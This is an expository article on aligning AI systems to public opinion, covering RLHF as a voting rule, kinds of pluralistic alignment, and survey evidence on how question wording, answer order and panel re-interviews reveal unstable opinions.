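# Aligning AI to public opinion when stated opinions are unstable

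## How public opinion came to be a target for AI, and three things it could mean

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend and within limits people accept. It needs an alignment target, which is whatever the system's behaviour should match or serve. The target might be the user's instructions, the developer's rules, or the views of a wider public. Most work on aligning AI to public views concerns large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

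Public opinion reaches AI systems through polls, ratings of their outputs and consultations on their rules. All three rely on people's answers, and survey researchers have known for decades that many answers change with the wording of a question, its place in the questionnaire and the day it is asked. Whether developers can align a system to such opinions depends on what they count as an opinion. It could be the answer a person gives, the judgment that person would reach after reflection, or the reasons behind the answer.

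### Why anyone would want this

People ask language models questions that have no correct answer, for example about abortion or the death penalty. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers then have no right response to steer the model towards, and it counts even a refusal as a kind of opinion. The response is still shaped by the views of the internet users who wrote the training text, the workers who gave feedback and the designers. If so, there is an obvious case for preferring the public's views to those of a few employees. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes this case in *Collective alignment* (2025), arguing that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI also does not expect smarter models to remove the difficulty. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says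 that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but does not settle which trade-offs between values to make.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues for pluralistic alignment, which represents disagreement between people instead of averaging it away. Its ethical reasons are that many societies value the coexistence of competing views and that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. It also gives practical reasons. For example, a researcher who wants to try out a questionnaire on simulated respondents needs a model whose answers vary as the public's do. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) extends the practical case to policy design, public communication and health guidance, where the spread of opinion in a population is often more useful than a single representative answer.

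Public opinion can still be wrong. Santurkar and colleagues doubt that a model should match American opinion exactly, and they note that matching some groups more closely could mean matching racist views. They intend their method for finding out whose views a model reflects, and warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately. Sorensen and colleagues similarly worry that a model that reproduces opinions in proportion to how common they are will express harmful ones too, unless someone first sets limits on what counts as reasonable.

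### How opinion data enter

Polls offer the most direct route to public opinion. Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They gave each question to a model and compared the probabilities it assigned to the options with the answers of Pew's respondents, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. Polls suit this purpose because experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, thousands of people answer, and fixed options are easy to present to a model. However, the dataset also inherits Pew's wording and answer options. A second dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, supplies national distributions of opinion, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes both as widely used. Some developers of new methods now train models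 on the survey distributions, rather than only scoring models against them.

Ratings are opinion data too, though few raters would think of themselves as survey respondents. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs that people rated or chose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual procedure. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives every response a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. In the common version of the reward model, the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ is

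$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance; a wide gap means near certainty.

The method gives each response a single score for everybody. Halpern and colleagues observe that it therefore treats disagreement between people as noise around a judgment they all share. When people really do disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election. They identify the voting rule as Borda count, given unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model. Borda count ranks responses by how often people prefer each one to an alternative drawn at random.

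Under this rule, removing a losing response can change which response wins. Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 51 votes to 49. But A also gets only 51 votes against C, while B gets all 100, so B has the higher score if the alternatives come up equally often. If C is removed, A wins, even though no rater has changed their mind.

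The third route is through the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a "constitution". *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training whose content directly shapes the model's behaviour. For its 2025 exercise, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four candidate responses to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Where the participants' rankings differed from the model's, researchers, or in one variant an AI system, drafted changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest.

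Other companies and researchers have consulted people differently. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, which draws a model's principles from public deliberation. Microsoft has published a draft code of conduct for its models and opened a consultation on it, as Daws (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Anthropic has held discussions with clergy, philosophers and other academics from over 15 religious or cross-cultural communities. Its stated aim, in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, is to learn from their accumulated thinking about good character. This is closer to seeking advice than to polling, because the number of people who hold a view does not determine how much it counts.

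### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things a model could do if its developer decides to represent disagreement. An example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three. A user asks whether the city should expand its car-free streets. Residents are divided between expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping access as it is.

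Overton pluralism requires the model to present every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. In the example, the model lays out all three positions. Overton pluralism assumes that people's views fall into recognisable positions and that someone can say which of them belong in the window. It does not require counting how many people hold each position, so a resident who wavers between the first and the second causes little trouble, since the model presents both.

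Steerable pluralism requires the model to answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If a user asks it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, its answer should follow from that priority and explain it. This assumes that the perspective has enough content for an answer to be faithful to it. A school of philosophy probably does, but "people over 65" is a harder case because they disagree with one another. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can reduce the people they cover to a stereotype.

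Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If 50 per cent of residents want broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model's answers should divide in the same way. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $g$ the group of people in view. On the left is the model's probability of giving the answer; on the right is the proportion of those people who give it. Sorensen and colleagues name the census survey and the opinion poll as places to find the right-hand side. This is the most demanding of the three in what it assumes about people. Each member of the population must have an answer to the question, and the pollster must be able to record and count it. Sorensen and colleagues concede that for many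 open-ended questions nobody may have frequencies to match, and that it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should represent.

Wu and Bodhwani, who surveyed work available up to October 2026, make this last point central. They separate the objective, which is what a model should do with disagreement, from the human reference, which is whose judgments decide whether it has succeeded. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. They use a hypothetical case to show why a developer has to state both. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent overall, even though it misrepresents both groups. When Wu and Bodhwani sorted the 29 papers that declared both an objective and a human reference,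 they made 18 assignments to distributional pluralism, 16 to steerable and 4 to Overton, with some papers counted more than once. Distributional pluralism, the most common objective, is also the one that relies most on countable answers.

After deciding what the model should do and whose judgments count, a developer must still make a third choice, which of a person's judgments to use. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a question of how to represent preferences, a design decision that cuts across their scheme, and they mention that repeated observations can help to tell disagreement between people from change within one person. The choice deserves more prominence than they give it. Sorensen and colleagues complain that RLHF treats human variation as noise when it is signal, which is a strong complaint about variation between people but doesn't automatically apply to a single person who answers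 yes in March and no in April.

### Three candidates for the target

On a Tuesday evening, a pollster calls Ruth, a hypothetical respondent, and asks whether undocumented immigrants living in the country should have a way to gain legal status. She says yes.

Ruth's yes is her expressed answer, which means the option a person picks when asked, taken at face value. Polls, ratings and rankings all collect such answers. If expressed answers are the target, the developer counts her yes and needs nothing more from her.

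Now suppose Ruth spends a weekend at an event on immigration policy. She reads a briefing, questions experts who disagree, and discusses the issue with a dozen strangers. Her view on Sunday evening is her considered judgment, meaning the view a person holds after information, time and reflection or discussion. It may be the same yes as before, a no, or a yes only for people who arrived as children. A developer who targets considered judgments wants the answer she gives on Sunday, but hardly anybody in the population has had such a weekend. OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in its own exercise, in which participants judged responses in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI concludes that better methods would allow more context and more time for deliberation.

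The last candidate is the set of considerations behind Ruth's yes on Tuesday. A consideration is a reason for favouring one side of an issue, and a person may hold it alongside reasons for the other side. Ruth has a neighbour without papers who has cooked at the same restaurant for fifteen years, and she thinks it would be cruel to send him away. She also thinks it unfair to people who waited years for a visa, and she worries about her brother's wages on building sites. A model that served these considerations might look for a policy that answers several of them at once, such as legal status after a fine and a long wait. It would not treat her as simply a yes or a no. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a related target, the "moral graph", which records the values people bring to a given situation and which of those values count as wiser than others.

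Any of these candidates can be combined with any of the three pluralisms. For instance, a developer could have a model match the distribution of expressed answers or of considered judgments, or have it set out the considerations on every side, which would be Overton pluralism about reasons.

Expressed answers are by far the easiest of the three to collect, but they can change with the wording of the question. If the pollster had mentioned that these immigrants broke the law when they entered, Ruth might have thought first of the people waiting for visas and said no. Her considerations would be the same, but the new wording would bring a different one to mind first. Suppose enough people resemble Ruth that 60 per cent are in favour under the first wording and 48 per cent under the second. A model trained to match the first figure perfectly would be 12 percentage points off the second. Interviewing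 more people would make both figures more precise but would not bring them closer together.

The question $x$ appears on both sides of Wu and Bodhwani's formula, so a model always matches opinion on a specific question with specific wording. They advise anyone using national survey data to check the wording and the date, and note that a rating depends on the question and the response options. This is good advice if people have an underlying opinion that each wording captures more or less well. But if they don't, and Ruth's yes and her no are equally hers, a model that matches the poll may be matching the questionnaire as much as the public.

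## Experiments that change the wording or order of a question

To find out whether wording affects answers, survey researchers randomly split a sample into two groups, give each group a different version of the question, and compare the results. Because the split is random, the groups should differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, chance produces a gap of more than about 6 percentage points only one time in twenty. A much larger gap almost certainly comes from the change in the question. Such a systematic shift is called a response effect, and it can come from a question's wording, its place in the questionnaire or the format of the answers.

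In one of the first of these experiments, in the 1940s, Rugg asked one random half of a sample whether to forbid "public speeches against democracy" and the other half whether to allow them (described in Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, *Positive vs. Negative*, 2016). In the first group, 54 per cent would forbid the speeches, while 75 per cent of the second group would not allow them. Forbidding something and not allowing it seem to be the same decision, so the change of verb probably explains the 21-point difference.

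Pollsters still get gaps of this size and larger, but some of them have a more ordinary explanation.

### Amnesty and a path to citizenship

In March 2026 the American data journalist G. Elliott Morris published a poll of 1,035 adults in Strength In Numbers, which is his newsletter. His article, *How you word a poll question can have a large impact on results* (Morris, 2026), reports two questions about immigrants without legal status. One proposed "an amnesty program" that would give legal status to people who had entered the country illegally; 45 per cent were in favour and 47 per cent against. The other proposed a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check; 76 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent against. The share in favour was 31 points higher for the second question, but Morris calls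 the difference a 60-point swing because net support, the share in favour minus the share against, was −2 for the first question and 58 for the second. He attributes the whole swing to wording and says the questions are about "essentially the same people".

The two proposals cover different people. The amnesty has no minimum stay and no background check, so it would include someone who arrived last month or who has a serious criminal record. The second proposal offers citizenship instead of legal status, but only to people who meet three conditions. A voter who wants to reward settled taxpayers and turn away recent arrivals would reject the amnesty and support the second proposal, and could give the same two answers each time they were asked.

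Morris also reports that 51 per cent of adults contradicted themselves on immigration. Each respondent in his poll got one or two versions of a question, with unrelated items in between. This was not a clean split sample, but it shows how the same person answered both versions. The 51 per cent figure, however, depends on what counts as a contradiction. Since 47 per cent opposed the amnesty and 76 per cent favoured the path to citizenship, at least 23 per cent would have given both answers if everyone had answered both questions. These people may just have noticed the conditions. The reverse pair of answers, yes to legal status for everyone and no to citizenship for the long-settled, is harder to explain, although someone who thinks citizenship goes too far could give it.

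A better experiment would ask four random groups about the same legal status. Two groups would see the word "amnesty" and two would see "path to citizenship", and one group in each pair would also see the three conditions. Suppose that 45 per cent favoured the plain amnesty, 62 per cent an amnesty with conditions, and 76 per cent a path to citizenship with the same conditions. Then 17 of the 31 points would come from the conditions and 14 from the label. Morris's poll does not allow this split, so it is not known how much of his gap comes from the label alone.

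The example suggests sorting pairs of wordings into three cases. Some pairs are equivalent, so nobody who understands both wordings has a good reason to accept one and reject the other. Other pairs concern the same matter but stress different aspects of it. Others, like Morris's, describe different things. A gap between the answers is plain evidence of instability only when the wordings are equivalent. If the wordings describe different things, the gap may show only that people were paying attention. A change of emphasis is the hardest to judge, because it tells people nothing new but may remind them of something they care about.

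### When the wordings are equivalent

"Forbid" and "not allow" mean nearly the same thing. Researchers have repeated Rugg's experiment on subjects as varied as X-rated films, smoking in public places and salt on winter roads. Holleman and colleagues cite studies that reproduced the gap, others that found none for some questions, and an effect in the opposite direction. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, nevertheless found that overall, as in Rugg's experiment, people are more likely to say no to "forbid" than yes to "allow".

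Holleman and colleagues then ran a much larger test on a Dutch voting advice website, which compares a user's views on 30 statements with the positions of the political parties. For a month before the 2014 municipal elections in Utrecht, the site randomly assigned visitors to versions that worded 16 of the statements differently. For example, some users judged a proposal to allow the most polluting cars into the city centre, while others judged one to ban them. Ten of the 16 pairs differed by an explicit negative, such as whether the municipality "can" or "cannot" cut down on social work. Both kinds of change affected answers across the 31,112 users, mainly among people with less education and less interest in politics. This is more troubling than the same result in an ordinary survey, since people who want advice on how to vote have some reason to answer carefully.

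The users' views may have stayed the same when the verb changed. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports experiments in which people translated similar attitudes into different answers. On a scale of disapproval from 0 to 10, someone might refuse to "allow" anything above 5 but agree to "forbid" only what is above 8. If they rate anti-democratic speeches at 6, they will say no to both questions, though their disapproval hasn't changed. On this account, Rugg's 21-point difference comes largely from people in the middle of the scale, whose views don't fit a yes-or-no answer well.

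The choice between "forbid" and "allow" may also affect how people think about an issue once they have arguments in front of them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments, with 655 participants, in which people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those asked to consider forbidding the thing judged arguments from the two sides more evenly than those asked to consider allowing it, and their attitudes moved further from where they had started.

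Agree-or-disagree questions provide a stricter test, because the researcher can reverse the statement. In ten of the studies that Krosnick (1999) reviews in *Survey Research*, an average of 52 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement but only 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite. In seven, an average of 22 per cent agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10 per cent disagreed with both. These individuals gave incompatible answers, and a difference in emphasis is unlikely to explain why someone would agree both that they enjoy socializing and that they don't. Krosnick puts the average tendency to agree regardless of content at about 10 per cent.

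Researchers can also keep the wording the same and change only the order of the answers. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, collected 548 experiments from telephone surveys that Gallup conducted between 1995 and 2000, with an average sample of 853. About half the respondents in each experiment heard two options in one order, and the rest heard them in reverse. An option gained an average of 2.19 points from coming last. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2 per cent of the experiments, and the first option had one in 1.8 per cent. The other 79 per cent showed no significant effect. Harder questions and longer options produced larger shifts.

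Holbrook and colleagues found that the typical shift was small across every suitable experiment that Gallup had run in those years, whether or not the result was interesting. Their figures are a useful check on the textbook experiments with gaps of 20 or 40 points, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that polls are worthless. But the Gallup questions had only two options. Order can have a larger effect in long printed lists, where options near the top have the advantage. In the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 66 per cent of respondents counted honesty among the three most desirable qualities in a child when it was third on a card of 13, compared with 48 per cent when the card listed the qualities in reverse. The two groups differed somewhat in education, so this was not a perfect split sample, but education is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

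### When the emphasis changes

The best-known experiment on a single word also comes from the General Social Survey. In 1985 it asked some respondents whether the country was spending too little on "welfare" and others whether it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor". Of the 719 people who answered about welfare, 19.3 per cent said too little, compared with 64.7 per cent of the 762 who answered about assistance to the poor. Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, compared this with similar questions in other surveys going back to 1968 and found an average gap of 39 points.

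Smith then examined what the word "welfare" brings to mind. He found that support for welfare spending and support for spending on the poor were equally related to racial attitudes, which is evidence against a common theory that "welfare" was a code word for race. In most of the surveys he examined, people who thought their taxes too high tended to oppose welfare spending but not assistance to the poor. He concludes that "welfare" evokes waste and bureaucracy as well as need. Someone who wants the government to help poor people but thinks existing programmes squander money can therefore consistently answer "too little" about assistance to the poor and "too much" about welfare, since "welfare" refers to the programmes rather than the people they are supposed to help.

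A more recent experiment by the polling company YouGov fits this reading. In June 2024 it asked 1,105 adult citizens a series of questions, using the phrase "government welfare" for half of them and "government assistance" for the other half. Both phrases referred to the same programmes, and the answers did not differ significantly. However, the comparison with 1985 is loose. YouGov asked mostly about recipients and about whether particular groups got enough, "government assistance" is not the same as "assistance to the poor", and the word "welfare" may have become less negative in four decades.

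Emphasis can also come from the previous question. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War experiment in which 37 per cent of Americans agreed to admit communist reporters to the United States when asked only that question. The other half of the sample was first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most favoured, and 73 per cent of that half then agreed to admit communist reporters. The question about communist reporters was the same for both groups, but asking about American reporters first also made it a question about fair treatment, and fairness seems to have persuaded about half of those who would otherwise have refused.

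*Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* uses the term assimilation for order effects that bring the answers to neighbouring questions closer together, as here, and contrast for those that push them apart. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) reports another case of assimilation. In a 1982 experiment, 43.4 per cent of respondents strongly favoured a compulsory year of national service for young men when that question came first, compared with 33.1 per cent when a question about young women came before it. All or most of the drop occurred among people who opposed service for women and presumably felt awkward about demanding it of men alone.

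Smith found the same pattern in a later version of the reporters experiment, which drew on national samples from 1976 to 1980. Asking about Russian reporters first lowered support for sending American reporters to the Soviet Union, but only among people who had just refused to admit the Russians. He argues that the previous answer often matters more than the previous topic. But the order also affects how many people refuse to admit the Russians, so the people who refused in the two groups are not quite comparable.

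Question order can change what people take a question to mean, as well as what they emphasize. In another experiment that Smith discusses, fewer people approved of abortion for a married woman who wants no more children when they had first answered a question about abortion in cases of serious birth defects. Smith suggests that people who hear the general question alone may imagine all kinds of reasons for not wanting another child, including a risk of birth defects. People who have just answered a separate question about birth defects may take the general one to concern healthy, unwanted pregnancies. They would then be judging a different situation, so a different answer would be sensible. Another possible explanation is that the general question simply seemed a weaker case by comparison. A researcher can't tell which of the three cases applies by comparing the printed questions alone.

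Question order often makes no difference. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel one question about solidarity within Germany and one about solidarity within Europe, and varied which came first. They found no effect on the answers. More than 40 years after the first reviews of such experiments, nobody can reliably predict which pairs of questions will produce different answers when their order changes.

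### "Don't know" and laws that do not exist

Many more people say that they have no opinion when the interviewer offers that option than when they have to volunteer it. The General Social Survey tested this in 1974 by adding a "don't know" option to its question about how courts treat criminals. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, found that a repeat of the experiment in 1982 gave broadly the same result. The effect of a question's form can therefore be quite stable even when people's answers are not.

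Questions about things that do not exist provide the strongest argument for offering the option. In 1947 Sam Gill, a market researcher, asked Americans about the Metallic Metals Act, which he had made up. They could say that it would be a good move for the United States, that it should be left to the individual states, that it was all right for foreign countries but not needed at home, or that it was of no value. According to Gill, 70 per cent expressed an opinion. The result is weak evidence, though it is still a favourite story about polling. In his article in the magazine *Tide*, Gill did not describe his sample or say how hard the interviewers had pressed for an answer. For their 1981 book on survey questions, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for documentation of the study, found none and concluded that it was best treated as an anecdote.

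Better controlled studies found the same behaviour, though less of it. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati estimated that 20 to 40 per cent of Americans will give an opinion on an invented issue, partly because of social pressure and partly because they guess from the wording what the questioner has in mind. Schuman and Presser found that people were significantly less likely to offer opinions on obscure or fictitious subjects when "no opinion" was among the choices. An opinion on a made-up law is a clear example of a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Even so, the answer need not be random. A respondent who wants to leave the Metallic Metals Act to the states may be reporting a real distrust of Washington.

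Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) draws roughly this advice from Schuman and Presser's book, that anyone who wants to collect informed opinion should offer a "don't know" option. Krosnick is more sceptical. People who choose it do tend to know and care less about the subject, but offering it does not make the remaining answers more reliable or less sensitive to the design of the question. Some people choose it because they are torn, don't understand the question, or want to save effort. When interviewers press them for an answer anyway, the views they express are valid and help to predict other things about them, so offering the option discards some real opinions along with the guesses.

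This is also evidence that response effects occur among informed people. The Dutch website experiment found larger effects among the less politically sophisticated, and several other studies suggest the same for the less educated. But Zaller and Feldman cite evidence that response effects occur in all types of respondent, and Krosnick notes that the order of the answers affects people just as much when they are certain of their views or consider the topic important. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by training a model only on the answers of people who say they are sure.

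### What a gap cannot show

A split sample can show that the version of a question affected the answers, but not which version is right. Morris's poll gives no reason to prefer 45 per cent to 76, and Rugg's gives none to prefer 54 to 75. Smith warns that a politician who saw only the "welfare" figures might wrongly conclude that it was safe to cut help for the poor, while one who saw only the other figures might wrongly think that existing programmes were popular. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* treats "forbid" and "allow" as equally valid measures of the same attitude. That is reasonable, but it means that one attitude yields two valid percentages.

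Real votes don't show which wording is better either, because ballot questions also have to be worded. In 2009 the Swiss voted on whether to ban the building of minarets, and *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* points out that such referendums could just as easily be about whether to allow something. The constitution gives the result legal force, but that doesn't show that "ban" was the better wording for finding out what the Swiss thought.

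The design is also silent about individuals, since each person gets only one version. Take the reporters experiment, and let $a$ be the share of people who would say yes in either order. With 37 per cent saying yes in one order and 73 per cent in the other, the share whose answer depends on the order is

$$0.37 + 0.73 - 2a.$$

The experiment's results are consistent with any value of $a$ from 0.10 to 0.37. At the upper end, 36 per cent of people would change their answers, all in the same direction. At the lower end, 90 per cent would change their answers, with 63 per cent moving one way and 27 per cent the other. These movements partly cancel out, leaving the same net shift of 36 percentage points.

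Question order can move people's answers in opposite directions. In one experiment that Smith examined, first asking people about their alienation from society, for example whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, lowered confidence in major companies overall but raised it among the least alienated people. The effect on individuals was therefore larger than the overall gap. Likewise, an average shift of 2 points, as in the Gallup experiments, could be the net result of many more people moving in both directions.

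A person can also be sensitive to wording without being unstable over time. If Ruth always says yes to legal status for undocumented immigrants, but always says no when the pollster mentions beforehand that they broke the law, her answers are predictable. Conversely, a small gap between wordings does not show that answers are stable. If every respondent answered by tossing a coin, about 50 per cent of each half of the sample would say yes, and the experiment would show no response effect.

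## Studies that ask the same people the same question again

Response instability is the share of people who answer the same question differently when asked again, even though nothing relevant has changed. Political scientists usually try to measure it with a panel, a group of respondents whom they interview again months or years later.

That last condition is hard to meet. Over two years, some people will learn something that gives them a good reason to change their minds, but people asked again after two minutes may remember their first answer and repeat it. Zaller and Feldman also point out that two interviews are too few to separate real change from random fluctuation, and the study that started the modern argument about instability used three.

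### Converse's two groups

Between 1956 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. The questions covered current political disputes such as school desegregation, foreign aid and federal help in finding jobs. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) reports that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Answers were least stable on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's loyalty to a party was far more stable than their views on any of these policies.

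Converse thought politicians' answers would be much more stable than the public's, and estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same positions after two years. But he never interviewed members of Congress repeatedly. He inferred the figure from how closely politicians' answers matched their recorded votes, assuming they would vote the same way on similar bills later. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, adds that the questions for politicians often differed notably from those for the public. Members of Congress also have a voting record to defend, so their votes could be consistent even if their opinions were not stable.

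Converse's case against the public rests on comparing how well people's answers predict their later answers over different lengths of time. He measured this with correlations, which here run from 0 (no help in prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction). If people change their minds gradually, the correlation should fall as time passes. Suppose one person in five switches sides for good reasons in every two-year period. After two years, 80 per cent of people are on their original side. After four years, only 68 per cent are, made up of 64 per cent who never switched and 4 per cent who switched and came back. Converse found no such decline. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did.

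He concluded that the public on any given issue consists mainly of people who have a fixed opinion and repeat it every time, and people who have no opinion and answer at random. This "black and white" model explains why the interval made no difference, since fixed opinions do not change and random answers are as unrelated to earlier answers after two years as after four.

Converse could also test the model. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so the switchers' 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. Those who stayed on the same side include both people with opinions and people who gave the same answer twice by chance, and the proportion of each determines how strongly the group's 1958 and 1960 answers should correlate. For the question about power and housing, the model predicted a correlation of .00 among the switchers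 and .47 among the rest. The actual correlations were .004 and .49.

The fit is very close, but Converse had chosen this question because he expected it to fit best. It was abstract and remote from most people's lives, and little happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. The other seven questions fitted less well, so only this one supports the model in its pure form. He gave .07 and .35 as an example of the correlations they might produce, and doubted that any of the seven would pass a formal test. He attributed the discrepancy to a small third group of people who had really changed their minds.

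Converse thought that each controversy had its own "issue public" of people with firm views on it, so the people who answered at random differed from issue to issue. Someone might have firm views on racial policy and none on foreign aid. None of the eight issue publics included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for power and housing included less than 20 per cent. People who raised a subject unprompted during the interview gave much more stable answers on it. If he was right, a developer who wanted to match only real opinions would have to leave out a large part of the public on nearly every question, and the people left out would change with the question.

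There is independent evidence that some answers are non-attitudes. In one study that Smith reviews, between 14 and 47 per cent of the people who could not define a term in a question expressed an opinion on it anyway. But Smith complains that Converse never made clear how empty an answer has to be to count as a non-attitude. Someone who has never heard of an issue and picks an option to be polite surely has no opinion on it. It is harder to decide whether someone has an opinion if they understand the issue, have never thought about it and give a sincere first reaction. Smith thinks answers lie on a continuum, which the model's two groups hide.

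### Stable attitudes and noisy questions

In the best-known reply to Converse, *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) built a model that allows for vagueness in the questions and answer options. When he applied it to Converse's data, vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers. On this view, each person has a fixed opinion, or true attitude, and the variation in their answers is measurement error.

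One of Converse's questions was whether the government in Washington should see to it that everybody who wants to work can find a job. Someone might agree while thinking of sensible economic policy and disagree two years later while thinking of a vast public works programme, without having changed their view of either.

In the simplest version of this idea, a person's answer at time $t$ is

$$y_t = a + e_t,$$

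where $a$ is the true attitude and $e_t$ is an error that is independent on each occasion. If nobody's attitude changes, the correlation between any two interviews is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(e)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity is spread out. If the errors vary as much as the attitudes do, the correlation is only .5, although nobody has changed their mind. The time between the interviews does not appear in the formula. Equal correlations over two and four years, which led Converse to posit random answerers, are therefore exactly what one would expect from stable attitudes and noisy questions.

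Converse had anticipated part of this objection. His questions seemed to work well for people who cared about the subject and badly for everyone else, and he argued that a faulty question should work badly for everyone. That is a reasonable argument, but people who already know what the dispute is about may find it easier to interpret a vague question consistently.

If errors are random, averaging answers to several questions on the same theme should cancel most of the error. With four questions and independent errors, the variance of the error falls to a quarter. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged more than 20 questions in some scales and argued that stable policy opinions are widespread once the error is reduced. They also found that political knowledge made little difference, with correlations only about .15 higher among well-informed people than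 among the poorly informed.

Averaging answers to many questions can make measured opinions much more stable. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) recalculated the 25-question economic scale for an American panel interviewed in 1992 and 1996. Among the fifth of respondents who knew most about politics, the correlation between the two interviews rose from .49 for a single question to .86 for all 25, which is about as high as the correlation for party loyalty (typically between .75 and .85). Among the fifth who knew least, the correlation rose from .22 to .52.

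However, Freeder and colleagues point out that averaging reduces random variation from any source. This includes variation caused by vague questions, by people with no opinion who guess, and by people who are torn and answer according to whichever reason comes to mind. Higher stability in the average therefore does not show that bad questions caused the instability.

Averaging also changes what is measured. A 25-question scale can show that a person is fairly left-wing on economics, but not whether they want the government to guarantee jobs, and a user who asks a chatbot about guaranteed jobs is asking about that specific policy. A stable opinion about a broad area is useful for some purposes, such as giving a model a general outlook, but it does not supply a stable answer to each poll question.

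### Knowing which positions go together

A better test compares two groups for whom the rival accounts predict different results. If vague questions cause the instability, they should affect everyone who hears them, but if missing opinions cause it, people who know more about an issue should give much more stable answers. Researchers had long compared people by general political knowledge, with mixed results.

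Freeder and colleagues took a narrower concept of knowledge from Converse and asked whether people knew "what goes with what", meaning which positions belong to the left and which to the right. Respondents counted as knowing this for an issue if, in both interviews, they placed the Democratic candidate or party to the left of the Republican one, or Labour to the left of the Conservatives. This is an easy test, but in the 1992–96 American panel only 19 per cent placed the two sides correctly on all five issues.

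People who knew where the candidates stood gave much more stable answers. Freeder and colleagues averaged each person's answers to four economic questions, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities, in a panel interviewed in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two years was .36 for people who misplaced the candidates on all four issues and .88 for people who placed them correctly on all four. General political knowledge mattered little, with a correlation of .57 in the least informed fifth and .67 in the most informed. Across six comparisons of people who could and could not place the candidates, in American and British panels, the average correlations were .82 and .34. Adding more questions to the scale hardly increased stability among those who could not place the candidates.

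The pattern also holds within individuals. The same person is more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they know where the parties stand on it than when they don't. Differences in how carefully people answer surveys therefore can't explain the result, since someone who answers carefully presumably does so on both kinds of issue.

On most issues, even people who knew the parties' positions often had unstable views if they disagreed with their own party. Exceptions included abortion and the legalization of marijuana, where people who disagreed with their party still kept the same views. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on a typical policy issue.

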